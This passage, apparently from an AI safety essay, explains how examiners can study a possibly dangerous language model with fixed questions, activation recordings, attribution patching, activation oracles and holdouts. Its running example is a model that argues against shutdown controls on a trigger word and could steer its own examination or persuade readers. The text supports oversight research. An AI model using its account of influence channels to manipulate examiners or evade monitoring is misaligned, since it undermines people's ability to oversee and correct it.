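The restrictions limit what examiners can ask a model, but not how they analyze the results. They can run the fixed list once, save the model's activations along with its answers, and then explore the files freely. A researcher can spend a month on answer 17 and ignore the others without revealing that interest to the model, because it is no longer running.

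### What a recording holds

A language model works through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. Suppose a model has 80 layers and 8,192 values per token, a question and its answer come to 1,000 tokens, and each value takes 2 bytes. One query then takes up:

80 × 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720,000 bytes, or about 1.3 GB

Saving only the running total that each layer passes to the next takes about 262 GB for two hundred queries, which fits on a laptop. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron values for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Saving those as well would add about 5.4 GB per query.

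Examiners need far more data to train some of their tools. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into recognisable features, is trained on billions of tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024) estimated that the activations for two fairly small models would fill about 17 pebibytes, or 19 million GB. *Llama Scope* (2024) avoided the storage by recomputing activations during training, but this meant repeating the work for some new autoencoders. With either method, the model can process ordinary documents chosen in advance without generating any text, so nobody has extra output to read.

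| Method | What it does | Works on a recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to find a given kind of information | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks activations into features | Yes, once trained |
| Translation into text | Has another model describe activations | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Estimates which parts caused a result | Yes, if examiners also saved gradients |
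| Activation patching | Swaps an internal value and measures the effect | No |
| Steering | Adds a chosen pattern to the activations during a run | No |

A probe can't show whether the information it finds affects the answer. To find that out, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

### Testing causes

Activation patching makes such a change. The researcher runs the model on the memo that led it to argue against shutdown controls, and on a copy that replaces the trigger word with a harmless one. She then runs the model on the first memo again, but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second memo and lets the later layers recalculate. If the argument becomes much less likely, that component helped to cause it. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which brings in information from other tokens.

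Every such test needs a new run. If she picks the component after reading the answers, the test counts as adaptive questioning, because her choice enters the model as a change to its internal state. The risk seems small, because software can save one number, such as the probability of the argument's opening word, without the model having to write the argument out. She can also avoid choosing by testing every head. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, so testing them all on one pair of memos takes 5,120 runs, which she can list beforehand, but she can't do the same for 2.7 billion neurons.

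Attribution patching estimates the results of all these tests from a few runs. Let M be the score she cares about, a the component's activation on the first memo, and δ the change that patching would make. The true effect and the estimate are:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = (gradient of M at a) × δ

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the activation begins to change. A backward pass, which works back from the score through the layers, gives the gradients for every component at once. Kramár and colleagues explain that two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a pair of prompts. The examiners can put all three on the fixed list, but they have to choose their scores in advance because the gradients depend on the score.

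The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. If M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 3² − 1² = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the method can miss an important component. In the first, the score is almost flat near a, so the gradient is close to zero, but the score changes sharply further away. In the second, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, the true effect is 1, but misestimating the 9 as 10 makes the estimate zero.

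The accuracy of the estimates has varied in published tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation with activation patching (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7% on a task about comparing numbers to 69% on one about recalling facts. All five fact-recall results were above 40%, which is discouraging for an examiner who wants to know why a model made a claim about her laboratory.

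Zhang and Wang also propose a correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. In the example with a², it adds the missing 4 and gives exactly 8. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, applying the correction in five small steps cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on a task about tracking names, but only from 53% to 49% on fact recall.

Exact measurements on a small sample may help more. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found patterns in the errors of attribution patching. On one prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, and the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in a similar way across prompts for the same task. They ran activation patching on a sample, calculated the errors, and used these to adjust the other estimates. This reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26%, and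 the error in average effects on fact recall by 75% to 79%. The larger gain requires many prompts of one kind, but an examiner's list may contain only a few of each.

An examiner could therefore register a sample of components for exact testing, along with a rule that software will also test the fifty components with the largest estimated effects. No human judgement would enter the model. She could still miss an important component. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, an attention head ranked seventh by true effect but only 27th by estimated effect, so a shortlist of twenty would have left it out.

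### Turning activations into text

Some recent methods let a researcher read activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. The researcher can ask as many questions as she likes about one recording of activations. But the answers may not be reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem how to tell whether such models explain what the activations represent or exploit shortcuts.

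*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a question. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

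The method has helped researchers find something they weren't looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message contained a plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data. They could have made that guess from recordings alone, but they had to run the model again to check that the word "vodka" in the user's message wasn't the cause, which they did by replacing it with "champagne".

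Many of the details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

For a dangerous model, another objection is that the descriptions may influence whoever reads them. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token query at just one layer would produce half a million tokens. That is far more than the answer, so a cap that ignored the descriptions would do little to limit the total amount of text.

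The source of the text is also a problem, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the verbaliser and the reconstructor as copies of the model they want to explain. If that model is a skilled manipulator, the verbaliser may be one too. Asking an activation oracle built from the same weights one question after another would amount to a series of fresh chats with a model closely related to the dangerous one, and the examiner's questions would again reflect her reactions to earlier answers.

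Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect the verbaliser to be honest even if the original model would have lied, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor still worked almost as well, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But paraphrasing doesn't protect readers from an argument made openly in a description, because the argument remains just as persuasive.

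Examiners could build the translator from an earlier version of the model, before the training they suspect made it dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their translators appear to work across versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Examiners could also use software to count how many descriptions mention, say, being tested, and see only the count.

Limiting an oracle to a list of possible answers can even make it more accurate. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. Scoring each word on a list of candidates was more accurate than letting the oracle answer freely, and gave the best indication of which answers were right. The oracle's stated confidence was useless. So an examiner who can list the possible answers gets better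 results without reading any of the oracle's prose. If she can't list them, she has to accept free text or give up the question.

### Patterns that appear by chance

A researcher who explores a recording freely can easily find patterns that aren't real. The model in the storage example has 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 values at the last token of each question. Suppose she looks for values that tend to be high when the answer argues against shutdown controls. If none is really connected to the argument, but each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming to be, she will find about 655.

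The usual safeguard is a holdout, which is data that researchers set aside for testing. The examiners could seal a random half of the recordings and explore the other half. They would then write down a hypothesis and its exact test, and open the sealed half only once. With 100 sealed answers, the measured frequency of a behaviour would usually be within about 10 percentage points of its true frequency. Different wordings of the same question should go into the same half, or the test will partly repeat the exploration.

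Sealing half the answers leaves fewer to explore. If a strange behaviour occurs in only 2 of 200 answers, there is about a 25% chance that both are in the sealed half. A holdout also doesn't protect against a model that misleads consistently, because the same false claim will appear in both halves.

A holdout loses its value if researchers keep reusing it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the holdout. The classifier scored over 63% because the holdout had helped to choose its attributes, although its true accuracy was 50%,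 since nothing can predict a coin toss.

Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the sealed data. She can examine the training data freely and ask the program to check any average she calculates from it. The program works as follows:

1. It calculates the same average on the holdout and compares the two, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
2. If they are close, it returns the training average, so she learns only that her figure held up.
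3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns very little about the holdout as long as her findings hold up, so she can't easily fit later ideas to its quirks. In the coin-toss experiment, the program kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than an examiner will have. If she wants 100 checks accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten failures, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires a holdout of about 14 million answers. They note that the theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use, and they used less strict ones in their experiment, but even that had 10,000 examples in each of the training and holdout sets.

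A simpler program that returns only "passed" or "failed" suits a small study better. Dwork and colleagues describe one, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also releases only yes-or-no results. A hundred such results have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. If the program stops after three failures, only 166,751 remain, so the results can reveal little about the sealed data. For a check fixed in advance, the chance that 100 independent sealed answers misstate a behaviour's frequency by more than 35 percentage points is less than one in ten billion. Multiplying that chance by 100 checks and 166,751 combinations still gives less than 0.1%. She could therefore make a hundred checks, choosing each after seeing the last result, and be nearly certain that none was off by more than 35 points. This would expose gross errors but not modest ones, so for a more precise answer she should save the sealed half for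 a single test.

### Practising on a weaker model

Before fixing the list of questions, examiners can freely explore an older or weaker model and base questions on what they find. That model's answers could also mislead them, but developers already know a good deal about a model that many people have used. The dangerous model can't learn from these conversations if its weights are already frozen.

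How well this works depends on how much the two models have in common. Earlier research found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. When a line of verse ended with "grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same plan in the more capable Opus 4.6. To test whether the plan affected the verse, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the model's activation and converted the edited description back into an activation. Substituting that activation consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5 but had no effect in Opus 4.6. When they instead added the difference between the original and edited versions, the rhyme changed in Opus 4.6 about half the time. This suggests that examiners can carry over a hypothesis more safely than the exact procedure for testing it. It doesn't show that the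 models plan differently, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer in Opus.

The accuracy of a tool can also change from one model to another. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the number task, attribution patching had an error of 7% with one Gemma model and 44% with GPT-2. A single-step version of their correction raised the error from 22% to 47% on the name task with one small Pythia model, but reduced it in every other case. An examiner who had tried the correction only on the other models would have expected it to help.

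The more basic objection is that the weaker model may lack the behaviour that makes the other one dangerous. Calculator hacking, for instance, first appeared in GPT-5.1, so conversations with its predecessor would have given examiners no reason to ask about it. If a model is dangerous because it can devise arguments that weaker models can't, a pilot with a weaker model may expose examiners only to arguments they already know how to resist.

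Examiners can partly compensate for the restrictions by training the weaker model to have the behaviour they fear, as in the auditing games, and checking whether their list of questions detects it. If the list misses the planted behaviour, it needs more work. Even if it detects that behaviour, it may still miss one that arose on its own or one that nobody thought to plant.

### Keeping readers and question writers apart

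Some discoveries will still require new questions, so a study may need more than one round. The examiners can reduce the information that passes between rounds by splitting into two groups. One group reads the answers and fills in a short form. The other writes the next list of questions from the form and the earlier questions, without seeing any answers.

On the form, readers might choose which of eight subjects needs more work and whether the writers should repeat the question, reword it, make it more specific or drop it. Eight subjects and four actions give 32 possible forms, or 5 bits. The model can therefore learn at most 5 bits from the readers' reactions in the second round, and at most 20 over five rounds. This may be enough for a search. In the two-round search for the word that triggered the argument, the second list depended only on which of 32 blocks contained the word.

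The form also limits how far the model can steer its own examination. Dwork and colleagues point out that a summary of k bits can lead to at most 2ᵏ different continuations, and the same count applies to the form. Suppose that for any list written in advance, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the answers would persuade the laboratory to loosen a control. If a 5-bit form selects one of 32 lists, the chance for the selected list is at most 32 × 0.1% = 3.2%, even if the model's earlier answers were designed to get the worst list selected. With a 10-bit form, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which is no help.

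As with a branching plan, the form should record facts about the answers, such as whether they mention a flaw in the test, rather than whether the readers found them convincing. Two readers could fill in the form separately and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

This arrangement protects the writers more than the readers. The writers never see the model's arguments, so they can't be persuaded by them unless a reader repeats them. The readers still see every answer, and the effects on them can build up, so a laboratory might bring in new readers for each round.

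The drawback is that the most useful clue may not fit on the form. In the auditing experiments, a clue about invented Anthropic staff led an agent to one planted behaviour. A form with eight subjects and four actions has no place for that clue, and without it the writers would probably have reworded the wrong question. Adding three terms from a glossary of 1,024 would let a reader report "user", "employer" and "Anthropic", and would add 30 bits to the form. Ten words of free text would convey the clue more reliably, but they could also include a short version of the model's argument.

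The arrangement also takes time and people. Five rounds with two new readers each require ten readers, plus the writers and whoever decides about the controls. They all need to understand the subject well enough to do their part, and few laboratories have that many specialists who can avoid discussing their work with one another.
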